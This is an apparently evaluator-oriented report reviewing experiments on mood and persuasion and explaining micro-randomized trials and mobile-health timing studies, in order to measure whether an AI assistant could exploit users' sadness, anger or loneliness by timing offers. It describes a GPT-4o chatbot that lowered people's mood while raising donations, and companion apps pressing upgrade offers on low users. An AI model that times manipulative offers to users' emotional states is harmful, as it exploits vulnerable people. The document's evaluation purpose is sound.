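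The original literature on ego depletion went wrong partly because journals preferred positive results and researchers had a lot of freedom in how they analyzed small samples. A meta-analysis of such studies will share their bias. The evidence on sadness and spending is much thinner than the evidence for ego depletion was in 2010, and it has not yet been put through a comparable test. It may still be right, but an evaluator would be unwise to treat the 0.43 estimate as settled.

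### Excitement, anger and misleading advertisements

Fraud investigators have long suspected that con artists stir up people's emotions before asking for money. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, tested this with 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40. Participants played a game in which they pressed a key quickly to win small sums or avoid losing them. The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of three rigged versions. Some players lost $5 early in each round and then won money steadily to the sound of clapping, which excited them. Others won early and then lost steadily to the sound of booing, which annoyed them. A third group played in silence for almost no money.

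After each of eight rounds, participants saw an advertisement that American regulators had judged misleading, such as one for a car product that supposedly saved fuel. Excited and angry participants both said they were more likely to buy the products than calm participants did, but they did not find the advertisements more believable. If the result is right, a test that checks only whether users come to believe false claims would miss emotion's effect on how much they want a product.

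The main analysis, however, excludes about 40 percent of the participants, keeping only those whose feelings changed as intended or, in the quiet version, stayed calm. This undoes part of the randomization, because people who get worked up over a rigged game may also respond warmly to advertisements, and the calm group has lost those people. The difference was weaker among participants who did not react as planned. The purchase question also told people to ignore the cost, which is an odd omission for a study of fraud.

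Older participants were more willing to buy in every condition, a difference unrelated to mood, and the emotions did not affect them significantly differently from younger participants. The emotions faded quickly. In the second half of a task that took about 35 minutes, excitement had returned to roughly its starting level and anger had dropped by almost half. A system would therefore have to act within minutes to exploit such a state, which is easy if it is already in conversation with the person.

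### Hot and cold states

Kircanski and colleagues drew on George Loewenstein's theory that "visceral factors" such as hunger, pain, craving and anger narrow a person's attention to whatever would relieve or satisfy them. Loewenstein also described a gap between "hot" and "cold" states, in which calm people underestimate how strongly a hot state will affect their choices, and people in a hot state underestimate how soon it will pass. In a 2006 experiment with Dan Ariely, sexually aroused male students said they would take sexual risks that unaroused students said they would avoid. The experiment included only 35 students and recorded their predictions rather than their behavior.

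The gap concerns how well people predict their own behavior, and it doesn't show that anyone else can exploit their emotional state. But calm users may be poor judges of how they would respond to an offer on a bad night, so surveying them could understate their susceptibility. An evaluator would do better to observe people while they are in that state.

### Sad people and weak arguments

Sadness may protect people from weak arguments when an assistant tries to change their minds. In *Mood and persuasion*, Bless and colleagues (1990) described two experiments with 162 female students. Participants in a happy or sad mood received a message that argued against their existing view, with either strong or weak arguments. Sad participants changed their minds only when the arguments were strong. Happy participants were equally open to both, unless the researchers told them to pay attention to the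 content.

A second experiment helps explain why. When sad participants had to do another task while the message played, strong arguments lost their advantage over weak ones. This suggests that sad participants had been examining the arguments and that the distraction stopped them. It made no difference to happy participants, who apparently hadn't been examining the arguments much anyway. So a sad user may be hard to fool when she is giving a chatbot her full attention, but could be easier to fool if she is also cooking dinner.

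The study is old and small, included only young women, and comes from the same era of psychology as ego depletion. But if its pattern holds, an assistant that relies on bad arguments would be most persuasive with cheerful users.

There is much more evidence on anger. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018) combined 55 experiments with 6,805 participants, in which researchers made some people angry and compared them with a neutral group. It reports effects as correlations, where 0.1 is roughly equal to a d of 0.2. Anger had no significant average effect on attitudes (−0.03) or intentions (0.06). It had a small effect on behavior (0.15), but 11 of the 13 studies behind that figure were about negotiation, and conceding to an opponent is quite different from accepting an assistant's suggestion.

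Those averages combine anger that a message provokes with anger that people already feel. When people were already angry about something else, persuasion was slightly less effective, with a correlation of −0.09 for attitudes. This is closer to the situation of a user who opens an app after a fight with her boss. Anger provoked by the message made no significant difference on average.

Argument quality mattered here as well, since anger made strong arguments slightly more persuasive (0.09) but not weak ones. In studies that induced more intense anger, the gap between strong and weak arguments disappeared. This could mean that very angry people stop weighing what they read, but the comparison is based on only five studies. The nine unpublished studies also tended to find weaker effects than the published ones, so even these small averages may be too high.

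The fraud experiment and the meta-analysis together show that the effect of anger depends heavily on what people are being asked to do or believe. Angry participants in the experiment said they were more eager to buy a product, but the meta-analysis found that people who are already angry are, if anything, harder to persuade of an opinion.

### Loneliness

Loneliness is the emotional state most relevant to companion apps, but the experimental evidence on it is indirect, because researchers can't easily make someone briefly lonely and instead have others exclude them. In Cyberball, a computer game built for this purpose, participants toss a ball with what they believe are other players, who soon stop throwing it to them. Carter-Sowell, Chen and Williams, in *Ostracism Increases Social Susceptibility* (2008), found that excluded participants were more likely than included ones to comply with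 a later request.

This supports the worry about companion apps, since agreeing to a request is one way to win acceptance, and a companion character can offer that acceptance. But being snubbed by strangers is sudden and insulting, unlike a quiet evening alone. Studies that link loneliness itself to scams usually compare lonelier people with less lonely ones. Such comparisons treat loneliness as a trait, so they can't show whether the same person is easier to persuade on lonely evenings.

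### A chatbot that lowered people's mood

Experiments with chatbots test the kind of persuader this report is about, but they don't necessarily settle whether emotional states make people easier to influence. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the EU and UK chat for three minutes with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was raising money for an invented wildlife charity. They randomly gave the chatbot one of eight personalities, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each participant then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

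People who had talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse and thought it less trustworthy and less competent, but they tended to give it more. Genç and colleagues describe this as a way to "trigger negative emotional states that increase compliance," and propose calling such techniques "affective dark patterns." People may have given more to relieve their bad mood.

The data don't establish that chain of events. Donations did not differ significantly across the eight personalities. The difference in donations between the pessimistic and optimistic versions was at the edge of significance (p = .05), accounted for about 1 percent of the variation, and ran opposite to the researchers' prediction.

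The link between mood and giving is a bigger problem for the explanation. Participants who felt better gave more, by about €0.52 for each point on the mood scale, and pessimistic chatbots lowered mood by about 1.85 points. If mood affects giving at that rate, the drop should have cut donations by nearly €1. So if pessimism did raise donations, it probably did so in some other way, such as by making the animals' situation sound more urgent. The link is also hard to interpret because participants answered the mood questions after donating, and giving may have cheered them up. Genç and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether negative feelings accounted for the effect.

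The experiment randomized what the chatbot said, which changed how people felt, but it did not randomize how they felt when the conversation began. It therefore provides evidence about systems that create a mood, which the timing calculation leaves out, but little evidence about systems that wait for one. To test whether waiting works, researchers would have to assign people to moods before the chat and then randomize whether the chatbot asks for money.

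### What an evaluator can assume

It is reasonable to assume that mood can affect how people respond to an offer, and that the direction of the effect depends on the mood and the request. The most direct evidence is for sadness affecting purchases, though it comes from small studies. These findings don't justify treating "distressed" as a single state that makes people easier to influence. Sadness and disgust had opposite effects on prices, and excitement, which is not a form of distress, raised interest in misleading advertisements about as reliably as anger did.

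Effects that look modest in a laboratory can be commercially large. Suppose that willingness to pay follows a bell curve and that 2 percent of people in a neutral mood would pay for an upgrade. If sadness shifts the whole curve upwards by 0.43 standard deviations, about 5 percent would pay, so sales would more than double. The figure would be 2.7 percent at the low end of the published confidence interval and 10 percent at the high end. An operator would gain very little from timing offers to users' sadness in the first case and a great deal in the second, and an evaluator can't determine from the existing experiments which is closer to the truth.

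Measuring susceptibility to a deployed assistant requires new data from its own users, responding to the requests it actually makes. The laboratory participants were mostly students whose moods had been induced minutes earlier by a film or a game, and they were dealing with a researcher they would never meet again. A sad user of a companion app is sad about her own life and may have talked to the same character for months. Almost all of these experiments also compared different people, not the same person in different moods.

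## How micro-randomized trials measure the effect of timing

To find out whether someone is easier to influence on some evenings than on others, researchers need many observations of that person, some with an influence attempt, such as a message, and some without. An app's logs contain both, but the app may have sent offers when the user was about to buy anyway. Sales would then be high after offers even if the offers had no effect. In a micro-randomized trial (MRT), researchers randomize whether the app sends a message at each decision point. The times when a person feels low and gets a message are then similar, on average, to the times when they feel low and don't get one, so any difference in what happens next, beyond chance, is caused by the message.

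### HeartSteps, step by step

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using the first trial of HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to move more. In the trial, 37 adults used the app for 42 days and wore a wristband that counted their steps. Each person chose five daily decision points, around the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. The team had first planned a decision point every minute, but earlier data showed that people's step counts varied most around these five times, so a suggestion had the most potential to change them then.

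At each decision point, the app first checked whether a suggestion would be appropriate. It sent nothing if the phone's sensors indicated that the person might be driving, or was walking or running or had done so in the last 90 seconds. It also sent nothing if the person had switched suggestions off, which people could do for one to eight hours at a time.

Otherwise the app chose at random, with a 30 percent chance of suggesting a walk of two to five minutes, a 30 percent chance of suggesting a minute or two of movement such as stretching, and a 40 percent chance of sending nothing. The team wanted people to see two suggestions a day. In pilot tests, people missed about one a day because their phone was in a bag or a coat pocket, so the team set the odds to send an average of three.

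The outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Five or 15 minutes might have been too short for people to act. The team worried that an hour would include so much other walking that it would hide the effect of a short walk.

Each person had five decision points a day for 42 days, or 210 in total, and the whole group had 7,770. Because each person provides so many decision points, an MRT usually needs far fewer people than an experiment that assigns each participant to one group for the whole study.

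### What the trial found

Averaged over the whole study, a suggestion raised the step count in the next half hour by about 14 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to 31 percent (p = .060), so the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

The effect declined steeply during the study, which the average does not show. On the first day, a suggestion raised the step count by about 66 percent, but halfway through the study it raised it by only 16 percent. The fitted line reaches zero after about four weeks. Qian and colleagues had expected people to get used to the suggestions or tire of them. A one-week trial would have found an effect of more than 50 percent, a poor guide to how a long-term user responds.

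Location may also have mattered. Walking suggestions raised step counts by about 53 percent when people were at home or at work, and by about 5 percent elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because the difference barely reached significance (p = .049) and was one of several exploratory comparisons. It made no detectable difference whether the app had prompted people the evening before to plan their activity.

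None of these analyses compared moods. To do so, researchers would need to record each person's mood at every decision point, before the app drew its random number.

### The effect that an MRT estimates

Statisticians call the quantity behind these percentages the causal excursion effect. In symbols, it is

E[ E(Y | H, A = 1) − E(Y | H, A = 0) | S = s, available ]

Y is the outcome, such as steps in the next half hour. A is 1 if the app sends a message and 0 if it doesn't. E is an average, and the vertical bar means "given." H is the person's recorded history up to that moment, including earlier messages and outcomes, location, and mood. S is the moderator, the part of the history the researcher wants to compare, such as mood.

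The inner part is the average outcome with a message minus the average outcome without one, among moments with the same history. Nobody can both get and not get a message at the same moment, so the comparison relies on randomization to make the moments with a message similar to those without one. The outer part averages these differences over all histories in which S equals s. If S is mood, the result for low moods is the average effect of a message when people feel low, which is the b(S) in the timing calculation. If the researcher leaves S out, the result is the overall effect.

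The trial randomizes messages but not moods. If people feel low mainly in the evening, and offers work better in the evening, offers will appear to work better on people who feel low, even if mood has no effect. A psychologist who wants to know whether sadness itself makes people buy would have to separate the effect of mood from that of time of day. An evaluator who wants to know how much a system could gain by timing its offers to low moods may not need to, because the system would benefit from the correlation whatever its cause.

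The word "available" limits the effect to moments when the trial could have sent a message. HeartSteps can't show what a suggestion does to people who have just switched suggestions off, and they may be the people whom suggestions annoy most. Similarly, if a pushy offer in a conversation makes some users close the app, the later turns that evening come only from users who put up with it. The estimate for those turns is correct, but it describes a more tolerant group than the one that started the evening.

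In an "excursion", the app follows the trial's schedule up to some moment, then departs from it once by sending or withholding a message. The size of the effect therefore depends on that schedule. Qian and colleagues compare a schedule that sends a message every other day with one that sends four a day. People on the busier schedule may have stopped paying attention, so one more message would do almost nothing. Similarly, an evaluator who tested offers at half of all turns could find little susceptibility in users who would respond strongly to a rare offer. For this reason, *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in the Presence of Cluster-Level Treatment Effect* (Shi, Wu and Dempsey, 2021) recommends publishing the randomization probabilities alongside the estimated effects.

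### What the weights do

When the chance of a message is the same at every available moment, as in HeartSteps, researchers can compare average outcomes with and without a message in each state. This no longer works if the chance varies with something else that affects the outcome. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, year-long HeartSteps trial in which a learning algorithm sets the chance of each walking suggestion, so the chance can depend on what has happened before.

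Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well the invented companion app's upgrade offers work when users feel low. The app has an 80 percent chance of making an offer in long chats and a 20 percent chance in short ones, and people in long chats are also more likely to buy without any offer.

| Low moments | With an offer | Purchases | Without an offer | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in long chats | 800 | 112 (14%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
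| 1,000 in short chats | 200 | 8 (4%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 1,000 | 36 (3.6%) |

An offer raises the chance of a purchase by 4 percentage points in long chats and by 2 points in short ones. The two kinds of chat are equally common, so the average effect is 3 points. But the bottom row suggests an effect of 8.4 points, because most of the offers went to people in long chats, who were more likely to buy anyway.

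The standard method for MRTs, the weighted and centered least-squares estimator, corrects this by giving each moment a weight. The weight is the probability that a simpler, imaginary trial would have done what the app did at that moment, divided by the app's own probability of doing it. If the imaginary trial makes offers half the time, an offer in a long chat gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and an offer in a short chat gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Moments without an offer get a weight of 2.5 in long chats and 0.625 in short ones.

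After weighting, the 800 offers in long chats count as 500, and the 200 offers in short chats also count as 500. The purchase rate with an offer is the average of 14 and 4 percent, or 9 percent. Without an offer, it is the average of 10 and 2 percent, or 6 percent. The difference is 3 points, which is the correct answer.

The imaginary trial's probability can differ between moods if mood is the moderator, but it can't depend on anything else in the history. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* (Lin and Qian, 2025) advises keeping this probability close to the real probabilities, which makes the estimate more precise. If an app made offers in only 1 percent of short chats, each of those offers would get a weight of 50 in this example, and a few purchases could greatly change the result. If it never made offers in short chats, weighting couldn't be used to estimate the effect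 of an offer there.

### What the centering does

Step counts and purchases vary for many reasons unrelated to messages, so researchers also model what they would expect from each person's history. The HeartSteps analyses use the number of steps taken in the half hour before each decision point. In simulations based on HeartSteps, Qian and colleagues found that including this count reduced the spread of the estimated effect from 0.074 to 0.067. Without it, a trial would need about 20 percent more participants to be as precise.

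The model of expected outcomes will almost certainly be wrong, because each person's history contains hundreds of variables by the end of a trial. Researchers keep the model's errors out of the estimated effect by centering the treatment variable. They code a message as 1 and no message as 0, then subtract the imaginary trial's probability of a message from both. If that probability is one half, a message counts as +0.5 and no message as −0.5.

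In the example, suppose the model doesn't use the length of the chat and predicts a 7.5 percent purchase rate at every moment. After weighting, the true average is 12 percent in long chats and 3 percent in short ones, so the prediction is 4.5 points too low in long chats and 4.5 points too high in short ones. But half of the weighted moments in each kind of chat have an offer, so the errors affect moments with and without an offer equally and cancel out when the two are compared.

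Centering makes no difference to the estimated effect when the probability of a message is constant, but it matters when the probability varies between moods. If offers are more common in low moods, the uncentered message indicator is correlated with low mood. A regression that underestimates how much people buy when they feel low could then count purchases that would have happened anyway as an effect of the offers. Subtracting each mood's own probability from the indicator removes this correlation.

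Mistakes in modeling the effect itself matter more. If researchers assume that the effect changes in a straight line over time and it doesn't, the estimate is only an approximation. Qian and colleagues checked this assumption for HeartSteps by fitting a flexible curve, which stayed close to the line.

### Why ordinary regression can mislead

Researchers who measure the same people repeatedly often use a multilevel model, which gives each person their own baseline. Because one person's measurements resemble each other, the model compares each outcome partly with that person's data from other decision points, including later ones.

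Using evening data to analyze the afternoon's outcome does no harm if the data are about the weather, which a suggestion can't change. It can bias the estimated effect if the data are about recent steps. Someone who takes a walk after the afternoon suggestion may be more active than usual before the evening one, or may be resting. Either way, the evening figure contains information about the afternoon's outcome, so including it in the model partly adjusts for the outcome being analyzed. Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias.

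Mood in a conversation poses the same problem, because the app may have helped cause it, as the sulking character does. The weighted and centered estimator avoids the bias by treating decision points as unrelated when it estimates the effect. It accounts for the similarity between one person's measurements only when it calculates the margin of error. Qian and colleagues recommend a further correction for trials with fewer than about 50 participants, such as HeartSteps.

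This protects the estimate of how well offers work in each mood, but doesn't show whether the app caused the mood. A trial could test that by making mood the outcome. In the Intern Health Study, a six-month trial with 1,562 medical interns that Shi and colleagues reanalyze, one outcome was the interns' average mood over the following week. An evaluator could randomize the sulking and record how the user feels the next day.

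### Outcomes that are yes or no

Many outcomes that matter to an operator are yes or no, such as whether the user buys, stays or comes back. *Robust Estimation of Moderated Causal Excursion Odds Ratio in Micro-Randomized Trials* (Yu and Qian, 2025) uses an example from Drink Less, an app for people who want to drink less alcohol, where the outcome is whether the user opens the app within an hour of a reminder.

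There are three common ways to express such an effect. The risk difference is one probability minus the other. The relative risk is one probability divided by the other. The odds ratio is one odds divided by the other, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Which mood appears to make people more susceptible can depend on the measure used, as in this invented case of an app that asks users to stay.

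| User's mood | Stays if not asked | Stays if asked | Risk difference | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Low | 70% | 90% | 20 points | 1.29 | 3.86 |

Measured by the risk difference, users are equally susceptible in both moods. Calm users look more susceptible by the relative risk, and low users look more susceptible by the odds ratio. All three measures correctly describe the same behavior. Yu and Qian recommend reporting all of them and contribute a way to estimate the odds ratio, which had not been feasible for MRTs. The risk difference is the right measure for the timing gain because it counts the extra users who stay. Since it is the same in both moods, an operator with this app would gain nothing by saving its requests for low moods.

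An analyst free to choose among the three measures could find that low moods raise susceptibility, lower it or leave it unchanged, so an evaluator should name the main measure before looking at the data.

### Outcomes that come several turns later

HeartSteps had no further decision points within its 30-minute window. In a conversation, decision points can be seconds apart, and a user who buys something ten turns after the first offer may have seen two more offers by then. The evaluator then has to specify what happens at the turns in between.

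The evaluator can let the trial's schedule continue, so that the effect of an offer includes whatever usually follows it, or can estimate what a single offer would do if no others followed. For the second estimate, the evaluator discards every stretch with a later offer and gives more weight to the stretches that remain. If the app makes an offer at one turn in ten, only about 35 percent of ten-turn stretches contain no offer, so the evaluator loses nearly two-thirds of the data. Making each conversation, rather than each turn, a decision point would avoid much of this loss, but it would hide any timing within the conversation.

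### Several kinds of message

The 14 percent effect in HeartSteps combines the effects of two kinds of suggestion, which Lin and Qian separate by extending the estimator to trials with several kinds of message. Suggestions to walk raised step counts by 21 percent on average (confidence interval 2 to 44 percent) and by 107 percent at the start of the study. Suggestions to stretch or move briefly raised step counts by less than 1 percent.

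This doesn't show that walking suggestions worked better on average, because the difference between the two was itself not significant (p = .10). Lin and Qian calculate that a new trial of the same length would need 93 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference they assume, which is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. They leave the sample size for detecting a difference between states, such as moods, to future research.

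An assistant's influence attempts vary much more than this. It may offer an upgrade, flatter the user or plead with her to stay, and each could work best in a different mood. Pooling these attempts could hide their separate effects, but dividing them into more categories leaves fewer examples in each. Because a language model writes each message anew, two offers are rarely identical, so the trial measures the average effect of telling the model to make an offer, across the different messages it writes.

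### Missing answers that depend on mood

Phones count steps automatically, but researchers usually learn about feelings by asking, and people who feel bad may not answer. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* examines this problem in a ten-day trial with people trying to quit smoking. Just before the app randomized a prompt, it asked participants about negative feelings and whether cigarettes were available. An hour later, it asked whether they had used a coping strategy. Participants didn't answer the later question for 35 percent of the 3,860 eligible decision points.

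Stress could make people less likely both to follow a suggestion and to report what they did. As a hypothetical example, suppose people are stressed half the time. A prompt raises the use of coping strategies by 30 percentage points when they are calm and has no effect when they are stressed, so its true average effect is 15 points. If people answer 90 percent of the time when calm and 30 percent when stressed, calm moments make up three-quarters of the answers, and the estimated effect is 22.5 points. Randomizing the prompts doesn't prevent this overestimate, because the answers go missing after the randomization.

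Researchers can look for signs that missing answers bias the results. In the smoking trial, people answered least in the last two hours of each day, so the trial provides little evidence about prompts sent then. Participants with a history of heavier tobacco use tended to answer more often than lighter users. But researchers can't tell from the available data whether people failed to answer because of the outcome itself, for example because they had just smoked and didn't want to say so.

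Mood reports are also sometimes missing. Participants hadn't answered the questions about feelings and cigarettes before 37 percent of the prompts that suggested an easy strategy. When a background variable such as income is missing, analysts can fill the gap with a constant and mark the value as missing, so they can keep the observation and still estimate the average effect. This helps less when mood is the moderator, because analysts can't assign a moment with no mood report to either the calm group or the low group.

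For a commercial assistant, outcomes are easier to measure than mood because the operator's systems already record sales and session length. An evaluator who infers mood from messages will recognize it mainly in people who write about their feelings, and may count someone who types "fine" on a terrible evening as calm. Asking everyone about their mood before each offer would include people who don't write about their feelings, but the question could weaken the mood's influence on how they respond.

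### When one person's message affects another

The standard method assumes that a message to one person doesn't change what another person does. This may be false for people who know each other, such as the medical interns in the Intern Health Study. Each week, the study randomly assigned each intern, with equal probability, to get notifications about mood, activity or sleep, or to get no notifications. An intern who got advice about sleep might pass it on to a colleague who got none, which would make the notifications look less effective than they were.

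Shi and colleagues distinguish a message's direct effect on the person who receives it from its indirect effect on someone else in the same group who receives no message. Their version of the estimator averages over groups of people, so its precision depends on the number of groups. They also found that the effect of notifications on mood appeared to differ between medical specialties, which the usual analysis would not take into account.

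Most people use companion apps alone, although some discuss them with friends or in online forums. The software itself may be a more important link between users. If an assistant learns from all its users, one person's purchase can change how often it makes offers to everyone else. Yu and Qian exclude trials that pool information across participants in real time, because their method assumes that each person's odds of receiving the treatment depend only on that person's own history. An evaluator could avoid the problem by stopping the assistant from learning during the trial.

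### What the randomization takes away

An MRT measures susceptibility well because it randomizes when the system acts instead of letting the system choose. Its main limitation as a test for exploitative timing is that it therefore can't show which moments the system would choose. In HeartSteps, the chance of a suggestion was 60 percent at every available decision point, so by design it did not depend on the user's state at those points.

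In the worked example for the timing gain, an app made influence attempts at 10 percent of calm moments and 40 percent of low ones. An attempt raised the chance of a purchase by 2 percentage points at calm moments and 10 at low ones. Suppose an evaluator replaces the app's choices with a 16 percent chance of an attempt at every moment. With enough data, the trial would recover the effects of 2 and 10 points, as long as the new schedule didn't alter them. It wouldn't measure how often the app itself makes attempts at calm and low moments. An app that never made offers to people who felt low would produce the same results in this trial, because the evaluator's schedule would replace its choices too.

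A large difference in susceptibility between moods therefore shows that a system could gain from timing its attempts, but not that it does so.

A trial in which the system keeps some control, like the later HeartSteps trial, can show more. If researchers record the algorithm's probability of sending each message, they can see how those probabilities vary with the person's state and use them as weights to estimate susceptibility. Commercial assistants may not record such a probability, and a language model that writes its replies word by word may never calculate one for "make an offer." An evaluator would then have to estimate how the system makes its choices by observing it when nobody is overriding them. Combining those estimates with the results of an MRT requires some caution, because users who get offers at a random 16 percent of moments may respond differently from users who get offers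 only on bad evenings.

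## What mobile-health studies found when software chose the moment

In a few health studies, researchers let software choose when to send messages encouraging people to walk more or manage stress, and compared the results with messages sent at random times or on a fixed schedule. The difference shows how much choosing the moment helped. The researchers mostly judged the timing by whether people answered, which is a weaker test than whether the messages changed what people did.

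### Which moments got a reply

In *Exploring the State-of-Receptivity for mHealth Interventions*, Künzler, Mishra and colleagues (2019) followed 189 customers of a Swiss health insurer who spent six weeks using Ally, a chatbot that coaches people to walk more. Each morning, Ally set a step goal based on the person's recent step counts, and each evening it reported the result. On about half of days, it also sent an update in between. Every conversation began with a greeting, such as "Good evening" and the person's name, and the coaching followed only if the person replied.

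The researchers treated a reply within ten minutes as a sign that the person was receptive when the greeting arrived. They based this limit on an earlier finding that people view over 60 percent of phone notifications within ten minutes and leave the rest for a long time. iPhone users replied to 21 percent of greetings within ten minutes and to 72 percent eventually, compared with 25 percent and 81 percent for Android users.

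People were more likely to reply quickly if they had just used their phone or if its screen was already on or unlocked. They were less likely to reply quickly when the battery was full, probably because the phone was on a charger out of reach. iPhone users replied more often on weekdays, and more often when walking than when the phone was still. Most of these signals indicate little more than whether someone has the phone in hand. Künzler and colleagues regard mood as part of receptivity, but they did not measure it.

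### Learned timing against random timing

The same group then tested whether software could use these signals to choose better moments. In *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (2021), Mishra, Künzler and colleagues gave a new version of Ally to 83 iPhone users for three weeks. They paid people for keeping the app installed, not for replying, and told them the study was about physical activity.

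Two or three times a day, at a random time, a server prompted the app to start a conversation. The app then randomly picked one of three ways to time the greeting. With random timing, it sent the greeting immediately. With the fixed model, it waited until a program trained on the first study's iPhone data predicted a quick reply. The learning model worked the same way but averaged two predictions, one based on the earlier data and one based on that person's own replies so far. It retrained itself each time the app used it, and it was not due to start until the eighth day so that it would have some replies to learn from.

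Both models used the same information:

- the time of day, and whether it was a weekday or a weekend
- the battery's level and whether it was charging
- whether the phone was locked, and how long ago that had changed
- whether the phone was connected to Wi-Fi
- whether the person was still, walking, running, cycling or in a vehicle

If a model did not predict a quick reply, the app checked again every five minutes for half an hour.

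The table shows the average result with random timing and how far each model's result differed from it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Random timing | Fixed model | Learning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied within 10 minutes | 28.4% | +10.8 points* | +4.4 points |
| Replied at any time | 65.6% | +8.0 points* | +7.7 points* |
| Replied more than once within 10 minutes | 26.8% | +9.3 points* | +3.0 points |
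| Average delay before replying | 90.5 minutes | −16.7 minutes | −4.0 minutes |

The fixed model raised the rate of quick replies by 38 percent, and Mishra and colleagues summarize their results as an improvement of up to 40 percent. The gain was 37 percent when they compared greetings sent to the same person, so the model was not simply reaching more responsive people.

It achieved this without predicting replies very well. On the earlier data, it scored 0.36, compared with 0.25 for random guessing, on a 0-to-1 scale that combines the share of its predicted replies that were correct with the share of actual replies it predicted. A system may therefore benefit from choosing its timing even if it doesn't predict people's responses accurately.

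### How close this comes to measuring timing gain

The app sent exactly one greeting each time the server requested a conversation, regardless of how it chose the moment. The comparison therefore varies only the timing of messages and not their number, as a measure of timing gain should. The reply rate is also the effect of sending a greeting, because nobody can reply to one that never arrives. This makes the trial a closer template for measuring timing gain than HeartSteps, where chance alone decided whether to send a suggestion. An evaluator could adapt the trial by overriding an assistant's timing at random and comparing the results.

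The 38 percent figure is probably too high, however. If a model found no good moment within half an hour, the app sent the greeting anyway, and the researchers counted it as randomly timed because half an hour after a random time is, they argue, still a random time. But these greetings went out only after a model had repeatedly predicted that the person would not reply quickly, so they probably lowered the reply rate of the random baseline.

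An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose people quickly answer 40 percent of greetings sent at moments the model rates as good and 20 percent of those sent at other moments, and that the two kinds of moment are equally common. Random timing would get quick replies to 30 percent. Now suppose 100 greetings are assigned to the model and 100 to random timing. The model finds good moments for 80 of its greetings, and the app sends the other 20 at bad moments. The model's true reply rate is 36 percent, a fifth higher than random timing. If the researcher moves those 20 greetings into the random group, the model's rate rises to 40 percent, the random group's falls to about 28 percent, and the improvement appears to be 41 percent.

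The message counts suggest that this happened often. The app was meant to select random timing and the fixed model equally often, but the researchers recorded 1,091 greetings as randomly timed and 691 as timed by the fixed model. A software fault that kept the learning model from running for the first weeks may explain part of the gap. An evaluator who copies the design can avoid the problem by analyzing every message in the group it was randomly assigned to.

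The gain in the trial may also have been smaller because a model could delay a greeting by only about half an hour, whereas a commercial app could wait for the best hour of the week.

### Whether the timing improved with practice

The rate of quick replies to randomly timed greetings fell by about 0.7 percentage points a day, as people lost interest. With the fixed model, the rate fell by 0.2 points a day, which was not statistically significant. With the learning model, it rose by 0.9 points a day and, on the fitted trend, passed the fixed model's rate after day 19. That rise was not significant either (p = .287), so it is only weak evidence of learning.

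The evidence is somewhat better for longer exchanges. The share of greetings that led to more than one reply within ten minutes rose by about 1.6 points a day with the learning model (p = .045), but fell by 0.7 points a day with random timing and hardly changed with the fixed model. Growing enthusiasm for the app would not explain this pattern, because it should have raised the rate for randomly timed greetings too. The learning model was most likely getting better at timing messages for each person, although it sent only 241 greetings, to 61 people.

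The overall reply rate, which included later replies, fell significantly with both random timing and the fixed model, by about 0.6 points a day each. People continued to answer quickly at moments the fixed model chose, but those who didn't answer at once became less likely to reply later. None of the trends in reply delay were significant.

The learning model had very little data. Mishra and colleagues expected each person to receive 40 to 50 greetings over the whole study, whereas a talkative user of a companion app could produce that many decision points in one evening. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how quickly a commercial system could adapt to someone.

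### A trial that found no advantage

Morrison, Hargood and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications*, tested learned timing in Healthy Mind, an Android stress-management app offered through British employers. They assigned each person to one of three groups for the whole study. The first group received up to three notifications a day at moments chosen by a model that used location, movement and time. The second received one a day at a random time in the early evening, and the third received one every three days in the same window. A technical error affected the first 85 people, which left 77 for the analysis.

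Over two weeks, the group with learned timing viewed 30 percent of its notifications and followed the suggestion in 25 percent. The daily group viewed 28 percent and followed the suggestion in 19 percent. Morrison and colleagues concluded that there was no meaningful difference.

Mishra and colleagues offer two explanations for the different result, one of which is that the model in Healthy Mind had too little data. This is convincing because that model trained on roughly two notifications per person and then stopped learning, whereas their own fixed model started with data from 141 people.

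Their other explanation is that Healthy Mind used the wrong information. In the first Ally study, which they cite as evidence, location had no significant association with replies among iPhone users, but it did matter for Android users, and Healthy Mind ran on Android. The Ally models also used time and physical activity, as Healthy Mind did, so their inputs overlapped considerably.

The trial's small size may explain the result. Only 25 people had learned timing and 19 had daily timing, so the true difference would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. People followed 25 percent of suggestions with learned timing and 19 percent with daily timing, a relative improvement of about a third, which is close to the gain in the Ally trial. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial doesn't rule out a gain of that size.

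Morrison and colleagues also compared the model with notifications sent between 5 and 8 p.m., which earlier research had suggested was a good time. This is a harder test than a comparison with notifications sent at random throughout the day, because a model can beat random timing and still do no better than a sensible guess. The harder test may be more useful to an operator, but timing gain is defined relative to random moments.

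### Mood and unanswered messages

None of these models used mood, but the moments they selected could still depend on it indirectly. In *Investigating Receptivity and Affect Using Machine Learning*, King, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for such a link among 45 healthy adults in Belgium, most of them young women. For ten days, participants wore a chest patch and a wristband that recorded their heart activity, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. Ten times a day, they received a text message with a short mood survey, which they had to start within 90 seconds. They answered 79 percent of the surveys, earning €0.50 for each.

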